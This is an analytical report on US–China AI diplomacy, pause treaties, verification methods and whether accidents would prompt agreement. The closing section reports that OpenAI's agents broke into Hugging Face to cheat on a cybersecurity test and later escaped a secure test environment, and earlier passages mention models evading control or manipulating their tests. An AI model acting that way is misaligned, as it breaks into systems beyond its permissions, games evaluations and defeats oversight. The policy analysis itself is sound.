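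Officials from both countries were nevertheless discussing AI before the Washington summit, China Daily reported on 21 September (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, focused on setting up a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted these talks with Trump's public rejection of AI guardrails.

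The summit produced the incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, since the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, though the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. Two days after the governments announced the results, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

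In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, on the eve of the Shenzhen summit, the governments had still not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

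Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and listed this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism. Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's risks and keep it under human control.

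Competition intensified three days before the meeting, when the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in data centres abroad.

Also in November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

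### How optimists and pessimists read the record

Optimists and pessimists mostly agree on what happened, but they draw different conclusions from it.

| Event | Optimistic reading | Pessimistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Officials discuss AI while Trump rejects guardrails | Washington is more flexible than it sounds | Trump decides, and he wants to win |
| The dialogue and the incident channel | Officials can build trust before a crisis | Even states that intend to race want to avoid misunderstandings |
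| The agreement on military decisions | Both leaders accept a limit on AI | It limits how armies use AI, not how fast anyone develops it |
| Tighter American chip restrictions | Washington gains something to trade for limits | Washington is trying to stay ahead |
| The *Qiushi* essay | The Party is starting to take extinction seriously | An essay does not commit the government to anything |

The optimistic case can hold even if the summits achieved little by themselves. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) accept that the Washington summit produced no formal AI agreement, but argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before the first crisis comes. An official who already knows whom to call could find out within hours whether a strange cyberattack was deliberate or the work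 of an AI that had escaped its developer's control.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) warned that the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could strain relations.

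The incident channel should change a forecast only slightly, because it would be useful in either game. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that both governments would limit AI if they trusted each other. If such governments would set up a channel 80% of the time, and governments determined to race would do so 60% of the time, the channel raises that 20% to only 25%. An agreement to limit training would be far stronger evidence. If 20% of the first kind of governments would have signed one by now, and only 1% of the second kind, an agreement would raise the 20% to 83%.

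The military agreement is also weak evidence, for a similar reason. A government can put a human in charge of every missile launch and still train stronger models as fast as it can. Bessent said the competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and that American developers had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### Whether a pact can work without trust

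In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman argues that the two countries can make a workable pact without trust. Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. She would limit the pact to preventing catastrophes, because neither country would benefit from AI that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone cause a biological disaster. She does not expect them to agree about surveillance, censorship or military AI.

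Wagman would have the two countries negotiate conditions for slowing AI development instead of a permanent limit on its pace. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was developing faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or stop specified kinds of development. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but says the pact only has to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

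A pact that penalizes cheating can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where each side does best to pause if the other does, without anyone becoming more trustworthy. If racing alone is worth 5 and pausing together is worth 4, an expected penalty of more than 1 makes racing alone less attractive. With a 50% chance of catching a cheater, the penalty itself would have to exceed 2. But sanctions might not deter a country that expected cheating to give it a decisive lead. The other side would have to discover the cheating while it could still respond.

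Wagman's brakes would also affect the leading country first. American models would probably reach the warning signs before Chinese ones, so the pact could require American companies to stop before their Chinese rivals had to. China might like this, but the United States would object. The two countries could instead agree that both must stop whenever either reaches a warning sign, but that would keep China behind.

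### Whether the United States needs leverage

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an essay published by Lawfare, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", which means deliberately holding back Chinese AI, and to give up throttling in return for pacing.

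Suppose a joint pause is worth only 1 to China, because it would never catch up, while a race is worth 2. China would then race even if it trusted the United States completely. If American restrictions slowed China's progress enough to reduce the value of racing to 0.5, China would prefer a joint pause. The United States could get the same result by making the pause more attractive, for example by letting Chinese developers catch up to a common limit or by sharing the benefits of American AI. Threats and concessions can also work together, since China gains more from signing if the United States then lifts its restrictions.

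Some of the year's events support Salib and Goldstein. China's dismissal of pacing in September is consistent with a country that is behind and does not want to lock in its disadvantage. The United States also has some leverage, since it decides which of the most advanced chips China can buy.

But restricting chip sales can reduce Washington's leverage over China. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, which would give Washington time to bargain. If they are closer than he thought, each new restriction gives China another reason to replace American chips, and the threat of withholding them will lose its force.

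The threat also has to come with a credible offer to stop. A Chinese official who hears that America must keep its lead has little reason to believe that Washington would lift its restrictions after a deal. Neither government's statements about the Shenzhen meeting suggest that Trump offered chip access in exchange for slower development.

It is unclear whether throttling would make the race safer if the talks failed. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead lets the winner take more precautions. In the race experiment, falling behind led to unsafe development. Throttling could therefore make American developers more careful and Chinese developers less careful. The overall danger would then depend on how much harm the country in second place could do.

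### Whether evidence could change China's position

Scott Singer, a researcher at Carnegie, thinks China's stance may change as evidence comes in from Chinese models. Chinese officials can dismiss an American company's warnings as self-interested, particularly when the company also wants to restrict their access to chips. They would find it harder to dismiss a Chinese laboratory's report that one of its own models had evaded control.

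In the game, such a report would reduce what China expects to gain by winning alone. It would affect China's judgement of the danger without any threat from the United States. If both countries found the same problems in their own laboratories, each would also have more reason to expect the other to pause.

The *Qiushi* essay partly supports Singer, since it shows that an official journal can discuss loss of control openly. It also suggests that China may not need to wait for an incident at home, because the most prominent cases of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, involved American models. But Beijing took no comparable step in policy. A government can believe AI might threaten human survival and still conclude that it should build the technology before a reckless rival does.

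The main weakness in relying on this evidence is timing. If Chinese models show dangerous behaviour some months after American ones, American developers could by then be further ahead and less willing to stop. If both countries' AI is already far beyond what they can control, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* predicts a race. Evidence from Chinese models would help most while the danger was still modest, but it would also be least frightening then.

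### Whether rivalry rules out agreement

The strongest pessimists think none of this would be enough, because neither government will accept any risk of losing. Their view is most convincing if the winner would gain a decisive advantage that it could control, which would make racing alone very valuable, and if a few months of secret work would be enough to win, which would make threats of later punishment useless. Many people who expect AI to automate its own research soon believe that a few months would be enough. But they also tend to doubt that anyone could control the result, which would make racing alone less valuable.

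Rivalry is also dangerous in itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. A government that took this into account would see less reason to race, even if it never worried about losing control of AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues therefore argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But their argument is about what governments have reason to do, and leaders may see their interests differently. Trump, for example, has repeatedly described AI as something that one country wins.

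The events of 2026 are evidence against the claim that the rivals cannot cooperate on AI at all. But each government has so far accepted only measures that required little sacrifice, so these events do not show that either would give up a capability it wanted. Forecasters who think both leaders already fear losing control of AI should consider a deal fairly likely once each side can check on the other. Those who think the leaders mainly fear losing the race should consider one unlikely until either side makes a real sacrifice.

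The Miami summit in December could provide a small test. If Trump and Xi define which incidents each country must report, the channel will become more useful, but forecasters will learn little about whether either country would slow down. They would learn much more if Washington offered to relax its chip restrictions in exchange for limits on training, or if Beijing held back one of its own models and invited the United States to do the same. If one country concealed a serious incident from the other, that would be evidence against a joint slowdown, because it would show that a government preferred secrecy even when it had little to lose by sharing a warning.

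## Whether a pause could be checked and kept

Even if the American and Chinese governments both wanted to slow AI down, neither would do so for long without knowing that the other had slowed down too. Some experts think a pause is technically possible today, and others think it is impossible. They often mean different things by "pause", which can be anything from one company stopping a training run to a worldwide ban lasting decades.

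### Five kinds of pause

| Kind of pause | Who has to agree | What somebody has to check | When a rival outside the pause catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company stops | Its managers | Nothing | Within a few months |
| All frontier developers stop | Their managers, within antitrust law | That no company is still training | When a newcomer reaches the frontier |
| One country paces its developers | Its government | That its own companies obey | In six months to a year |
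| The US and China agree on a limit | Two governments | Data centres in both countries | In a couple of years |
| Global ban | Nearly all governments | Chips and research everywhere | Never, if enforcement works |

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible, while Lifland and colleagues think the US government could start pacing American developers today. These claims are compatible because the government can order American companies to admit auditors but has no such power over Chinese companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff in laboratories and data centres could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. But inspectors can work only in places they know about, so someone can accept this argument and still doubt that a global ban would stop a secret project.

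Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at a similar four to eight months, but they think China would need about a year to close it. Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and if American progress stopped, they would have less and less left to copy as they caught up.

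Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for this. Suppose the capability gap is *G*, and each month the follower closes a fixed amount *a* through its own research and a share *δ* of the remaining gap by copying. It then catches up after ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) ÷ *δ* months. For a six-month lead to last a year, copying must account for about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured the real share. If it is much lower, a country that stops alone has less time than Lifland and colleagues expect.

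### A draft of a global ban

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty for a global ban. It would prevent superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. It would limit the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

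| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report the run in advance and use only approved techniques; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would have covered some models that already existed.

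To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, into facilities it had declared to the other members. Companies could still own their chips. Few private individuals would be affected, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could train small models but would find a banned run impractically slow.

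Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. It helps that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

A technical body would run the system under an executive council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Both countries would continue to gather their own intelligence. If the council called for an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would decide by consensus, so as drafted, either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention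 gives countries no right to refuse such inspections, though no member has ever demanded one. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but it would also give a secret project more time.

A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or seize the hardware or use military force against it, even in a country that had never signed. Countries could leave with 12 months' notice, but they would first have to give up their large clusters and their equipment for making advanced chips.

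Scher and colleagues believed that this would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. In August 2025 they assumed that inspectors could concentrate on training, because existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption has become doubtful now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Inspectors would probably also have to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

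Other designs rely more on rewards than on force. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers national rules, an inspection agency and a non-proliferation treaty modelled on their nuclear counterparts, and an American-led partnership of allies. Countries would join mainly to get access to advanced AI chips. Building such institutions may take years or decades, which is too slow for anyone who shares Kokotajlo's timelines.

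### How inspectors would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveyed verification methods and found that most needed years of research. The ratings below are based mainly on that survey.

| Method | What it would establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Available now |
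| Interviews and rewards for whistleblowers | Whether insiders know of a secret project | Available now |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips can answer users but cannot train a large model together | Needs modest development |
| Repeating a sample of the work a data centre has logged | The log is honest | Needs development |
| Chips that report their own location | Nobody has moved them | Needs development |
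| A tamper-proof processor attached to each chip | What the chip is computing | Needs development |
| AI inspectors that both governments trust | Compliance, without revealing secrets | Speculative |
| Reliable lie detection | Officials and researchers are telling the truth | Speculative |

Slow connections between groups of chips would hinder training but barely affect the answering of users' questions. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips used to answer questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the building. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would have to keep checking that nobody had added a faster cable.

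To check a log, inspectors would rerun some of the recorded work on other computers and see whether the results matched. They would then add up the chip time the log accounted for and check whether enough was left over for a banned training run. One side might use the computers that did the reruns to steal the other's secrets, so both governments would have to trust those computers, and no facility exists that meets this requirement.

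Chips that report their location have a similar weakness. Each would prove its identity with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues, citing earlier research, expected a robust version to take two to five years. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-proof processor in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips.

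Governments can often avoid waiting for these devices by giving inspectors more access. A country that lets foreign inspectors walk through its data centres does not need chips that report their own location. The methods available now are therefore the most intrusive, and whether verification is ready depends on how much intrusion each government will accept.

### Pacing within one country

The domestic rules that Lifland and colleagues proposed in August 2026 avoid most of these difficulties. The US government could place auditors inside American companies without getting China's consent or searching for chips abroad. It could start with a temporary pause and work up to a cap on risk, the hardest rule to run well. Lifland and colleagues would first reserve about 5% of computing power for published safety research, a share small enough that companies would do little harm even if they misused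 all of it. They would raise the share to about 25% once auditors had seen how companies behaved.

But domestic pacing gains a year or so at most unless China follows. In one worked example, Lifland and colleagues suppose that AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that American rules could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. They acknowledge that 40% is still enormously high, and contrast it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Scher and colleagues, who consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, would not count a cut to 40% as success.

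The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a conditional version. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research were too dangerous. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move its chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. This would cause little disruption if AI never became able to do the dangerous research. But it would delay any slowdown until AI was close to the point where, according to the AI Futures Project, a year may not be enough.

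### Better algorithms and hidden chips

The most serious technical objection to a limit on computing power is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 16 H100 chips today would take about five after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

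They propose banning the research as well, and Scher lists 28 ways to enforce such a ban, from auditors inside companies to sting operations. The evidence on whether this could work is mixed. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would need bigger, more visible clusters to find out which were useful.

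Probably no more than tens of thousands of people can do this research, and most of them would obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, one year's advances would take at least ten years. But the guess applies only while people do the research. AI systems that can do it are easy to copy and harder to find than human experts, so a research ban would be much more convincing before AI research is automated than after.

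A treaty also could not recall the models people have already downloaded. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and ban only extensive further training. People could still find better ways to prompt those models, so a pause would hold capabilities only roughly steady.

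Hidden data centres are easier to assess, because the chance of finding one depends heavily on its size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the efficiency they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s would break the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days. A run a hundred times larger would take more than three years with the same chips, and in that time an employee might talk or an agency might notice the purchases. So a country could probably cheat a little without being noticed, but would find it much harder to overtake the frontier in secret, unless better algorithms let it do so with few chips.

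### Why a pause gets harder to keep

In Gan's model, a pause can weaken even while both countries obey it. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. But both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that started a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would need 5.7. Inspectors therefore have less and less time to discover cheating while the leader can still respond.

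They do not have to be certain of discovering it. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and an open race, which follows if the other side finds out in time, is worth 1. A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating no better than complying:

(0.32 × 1) + (0.68 × 3.2) ≈ 2.5

As the available time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the chance of discovery at 32%. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Doubling the cost of monitoring makes a deal impossible from the start, while halving it extends the pause to about 32 months, still short of the five years that the halt in Plan A is meant to last.

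Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the dates are not predictions. Gan also assumes that overtaking a halted leader is decisive in itself, although in the main example the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. Governments could also delay these dates by limiting chip production, as the draft by Scher and colleagues allows. A 32% chance of discovery deters only a government that follows the model's calculation, and one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

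The same growth in computing power could cause a sudden jump when the pause ends. If computing power doubled every six months for five years, developers would restart with about a thousand times as much as they had when they stopped. Lifland and colleagues warn that AI could then advance very fast, especially if the agreement collapsed without warning. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. Scher and colleagues mention a similar option, switches that would let either country permanently disable the other's clusters.

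Supporters of a pause reply that years of safety research would make the jump less dangerous. In Gan's model, a one-year joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a two-year pause cuts it to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced AI, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. If the second country continues its own development, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%. The value of a pause may thus depend less on its length than on what the two countries have agreed to do afterwards.

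### Power and cost

Enforcing a global ban would give governments new powers to track researchers and monitor computing. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might put one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. This argument persuades only people who expect superintelligence, since someone who shares Timothy B. Lee's doubts would see more surveillance and no benefit. Smaller countries have a separate objection, which is that the United States and China could amend the treaty for everyone by agreeing between themselves.

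The choice of rule also affects the risk of abuse. Lifland and colleagues note that a rule based on a fixed share of computing power applies equally to every company, whereas a government could use a subjective judgement about risk to punish a company it disliked. A rule based on judgement, which they consider ideal, therefore requires the most trust in the government.

Any long pause would have a high economic cost, which Scher and colleagues do not deny. Companies have invested in the expectation of better models, and patients might wait longer for new treatments. The draft reduces these losses by allowing existing models and specialized AI for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Domestic pacing reduces them further by moving chips from research to customers. Better inspections would not settle how much of the remaining loss is acceptable, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe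 is.

### Agreeing on a way out

A government deciding whether to sign will also ask how the restrictions would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None set conditions for ending the restrictions once they had achieved their purpose. The treaties mainly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave.

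This omission matters more for AI. A ban on biological weapons can last forever without anyone losing much, but most proposals to limit AI assume that development will resume once it is safe. If the treaty does not define "safe", a country that wants to restart has to persuade rivals who may benefit from refusing. China might fear that the United States would use safety as an excuse to keep it in second place, and American companies might fear that a temporary pause would become permanent. A government that expects rivals to block it from resuming development has reason not to sign, or to sign and prepare to cheat.

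Finke graded possible conditions for ending a pause by how well they track the real danger, how easily countries could verify that they had been met, and how much freedom they leave each country.

| Way out | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Preserves freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Right to leave after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
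| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Progress on safety is the condition that best tracks the danger, but it is hard to write down because experts do not agree on what would be enough. Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier after extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

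These terms would be easier for governments to accept than those of Scher and colleagues, whose draft has no end date and requires countries that leave to surrender their chips. But the pause would be weaker, because a country that wanted to race again could reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Developers who expected this would spend the fifth year preparing to restart. Scher and colleagues also doubt that five years would be long enough to make superintelligence safe. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a pause that governments would accept and one that would last as long as safety researchers want.

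### Technical feasibility and political will

Many people who disagree about the odds of a pause agree about how well verification would work. Suppose two forecasters both think there is an 80% chance that it would work if the US and Chinese governments wanted it to. One gives a 50% chance that both governments will want it in time, and the other gives 10%. Their overall forecasts are then 40% and 8%. Perfect verification would raise these only to 50% and 10%.

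Better verification could also make governments more willing to agree to a pause, though that calculation treats their willingness as fixed. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. An American official might accept a limit on training but refuse to let Chinese inspectors into a data centre that also serves the military. That official might agree to verification by a device that revealed only whether the limit was being kept.

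Rivals can develop such methods before they agree on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests, work that helped later arms control agreements. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the United States and China to use their September summit to start gaining time for safety research, but the summit produced only the dialogue and the incident channel.

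A small trial would help show whether technology or politics is the main obstacle. American and Chinese inspectors could count the chips in one ordinary commercial data centre in each country and return a few months later to check that none had moved. This would require no new technology and reveal few secrets. If both governments agreed, pessimists about political will should become somewhat more hopeful. If either refused even this, better verification devices alone would probably not produce a pause.

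## Whether an accident would bring agreement, and which past cases compare

Neither Washington nor Beijing has been willing to slow its own developers, and many optimists expect that only a frightening accident will change that. More than 70% of CFR's respondents think a serious accident would make governance more coherent. But an accident helps only if it is serious but doesn't kill everyone, happens while governments can still act, and leads them to cooperate. A forecaster can expect any one of these conditions to be met and doubt the others.

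### Whether a serious accident will come in time

In the spring of 2026, the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters agreed about the timing. If such an event happens, both groups gave a 25% chance that it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall forecast for each date:

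| | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16% | 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 18% | 35% | 70% |

The panel expects people to survive nearly all of these events. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave only a 5% chance that by 2050 an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Some people who fear superintelligence disagree, arguing that an AI capable of taking over would avoid causing small accidents first because these would put people on guard.

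Whether 2035 is early enough again depends on how fast AI advances. On the panel's timeline, governments would have about 15 years to respond, but on the AI Futures Project's timeline, most of the accidents in the table would come too late. However, faster progress would probably bring accidents forward too, so combining the panel's accident dates with the project's timeline could mislead. The panel's forecasters agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

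Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Many of these events would have more than one possible culprit. After a blackout, for example, people could suspect the power company, the AI developer and a foreign government.

Some harm may never produce a shock. The median expert expects Americans to report $70 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly, against $46 billion if it progresses slowly. The extra $24 billion would be spread across thousands of separate frauds, which would not alarm a president as much as a single disaster would.

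However, an incident can frighten people without meeting the panel's threshold. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, yet it helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. The panel's figures may therefore understate the chance of a warning shot and be of little use for estimating the chance of one that governments cannot ignore.

### Why a crisis might bring governments together

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House make the fullest case for optimism. They argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. More often, experts understand a risk for years, and governments act once a visible failure makes inaction look worse than compromise.

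Their leading example is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986. By September, governments had adopted two conventions requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could cross borders and to help one another respond. Wilkinson and colleagues say that Cold War tensions had previously blocked binding agreements on nuclear safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, so diplomats had somewhere to negotiate.

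The two conventions signed after Chernobyl are good evidence that rivals can reach agreements quickly after a disaster. They are weaker evidence that rivals would agree to a pause, because neither convention stopped any country from building reactors or weapons. Both are more like the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September than like a limit on training.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to more demanding rules. It wiped more than $2 trillion off the value of assets worldwide, and governments responded by creating the Financial Stability Board to watch for shared risks. They also imposed a cost on a powerful industry through new international standards, known as Basel III. These made banks hold more capital, which reduces the damage when loans go bad but makes lending less profitable.

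Wilkinson and colleagues trace this response to four conditions:

- The crisis hit all the major economies at once, so they had similar reasons to cooperate.
- Officials understood how the damage spread and could describe it in the same terms.
- Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed.
- Emergency powers let a few people make decisions quickly.

Two other crises led to less cooperation. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but few international rules followed, because no institution had the authority or a plan ready. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization did have a mandate, but governments still mostly acted separately. More than 7 million people died by the official count,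 so even a very deadly crisis can fail to produce cooperation.

Wilkinson and colleagues accept that many crises change nothing and that the chance to act passes as attention moves on. They therefore want governments to draft treaties, agree on unacceptable risks and work out how to shut models down before a crisis. If they are right, a forecaster should consider both how likely an accident is and how well governments have prepared.

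### How an accident could make agreement harder

Governments can deny that an accident happened. The Soviet authorities said nothing in public about Chernobyl for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. An AI that escaped from a Chinese or American laboratory would leave no comparable physical trace for other countries to detect.

Governments can also blame a rival for an accident. Early in the pandemic, President Trump spoke of the "Chinese virus", while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. The World Health Organization's members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until 2025, and the United States took no part. An AI incident could be easier to misattribute than a virus, since a cyberattack by an escaped AI may look exactly like one that a government ordered.

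Finally, a shock can strengthen the argument for abandoning an arms control agreement, because a frightened government may decide that it needs to be stronger. Three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. He said the treaty stopped Americans from defending themselves against terrorists and hostile states.

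The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to both arms control and an arms buildup. Within ten months, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But the Soviet Union, which had been the weaker side, went from a few dozen intercontinental missiles to more than a thousand by 1970. China is behind in AI and could likewise respond to a crisis by trying harder to catch up.

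A simple calculation shows how much an accident would have to achieve. Suppose a good US–China deal by 2035 has a 10% chance without a serious accident and a 40% chance with one. Using the experts' 31% for the accident, the overall chance is:

(0.31 × 40%) + (0.69 × 10%) ≈ 19%

The possibility of an accident adds about nine percentage points to the chance of a deal. Even if an accident guaranteed a deal, the total chance would be only 38%. Someone who gives odds as high as Alexander's must therefore expect more accidents than the panel does, allow more time, or believe that smaller warnings will be enough.

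### What followed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The response since then is partial evidence of how people react to smaller warnings.

OpenAI responded first. It disclosed the attack on 21 July and, besides pausing training, published a report in August that promised better isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. These measures were not enough to stop agents from escaping a secure test environment again in September, shortly before the company's second pause, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

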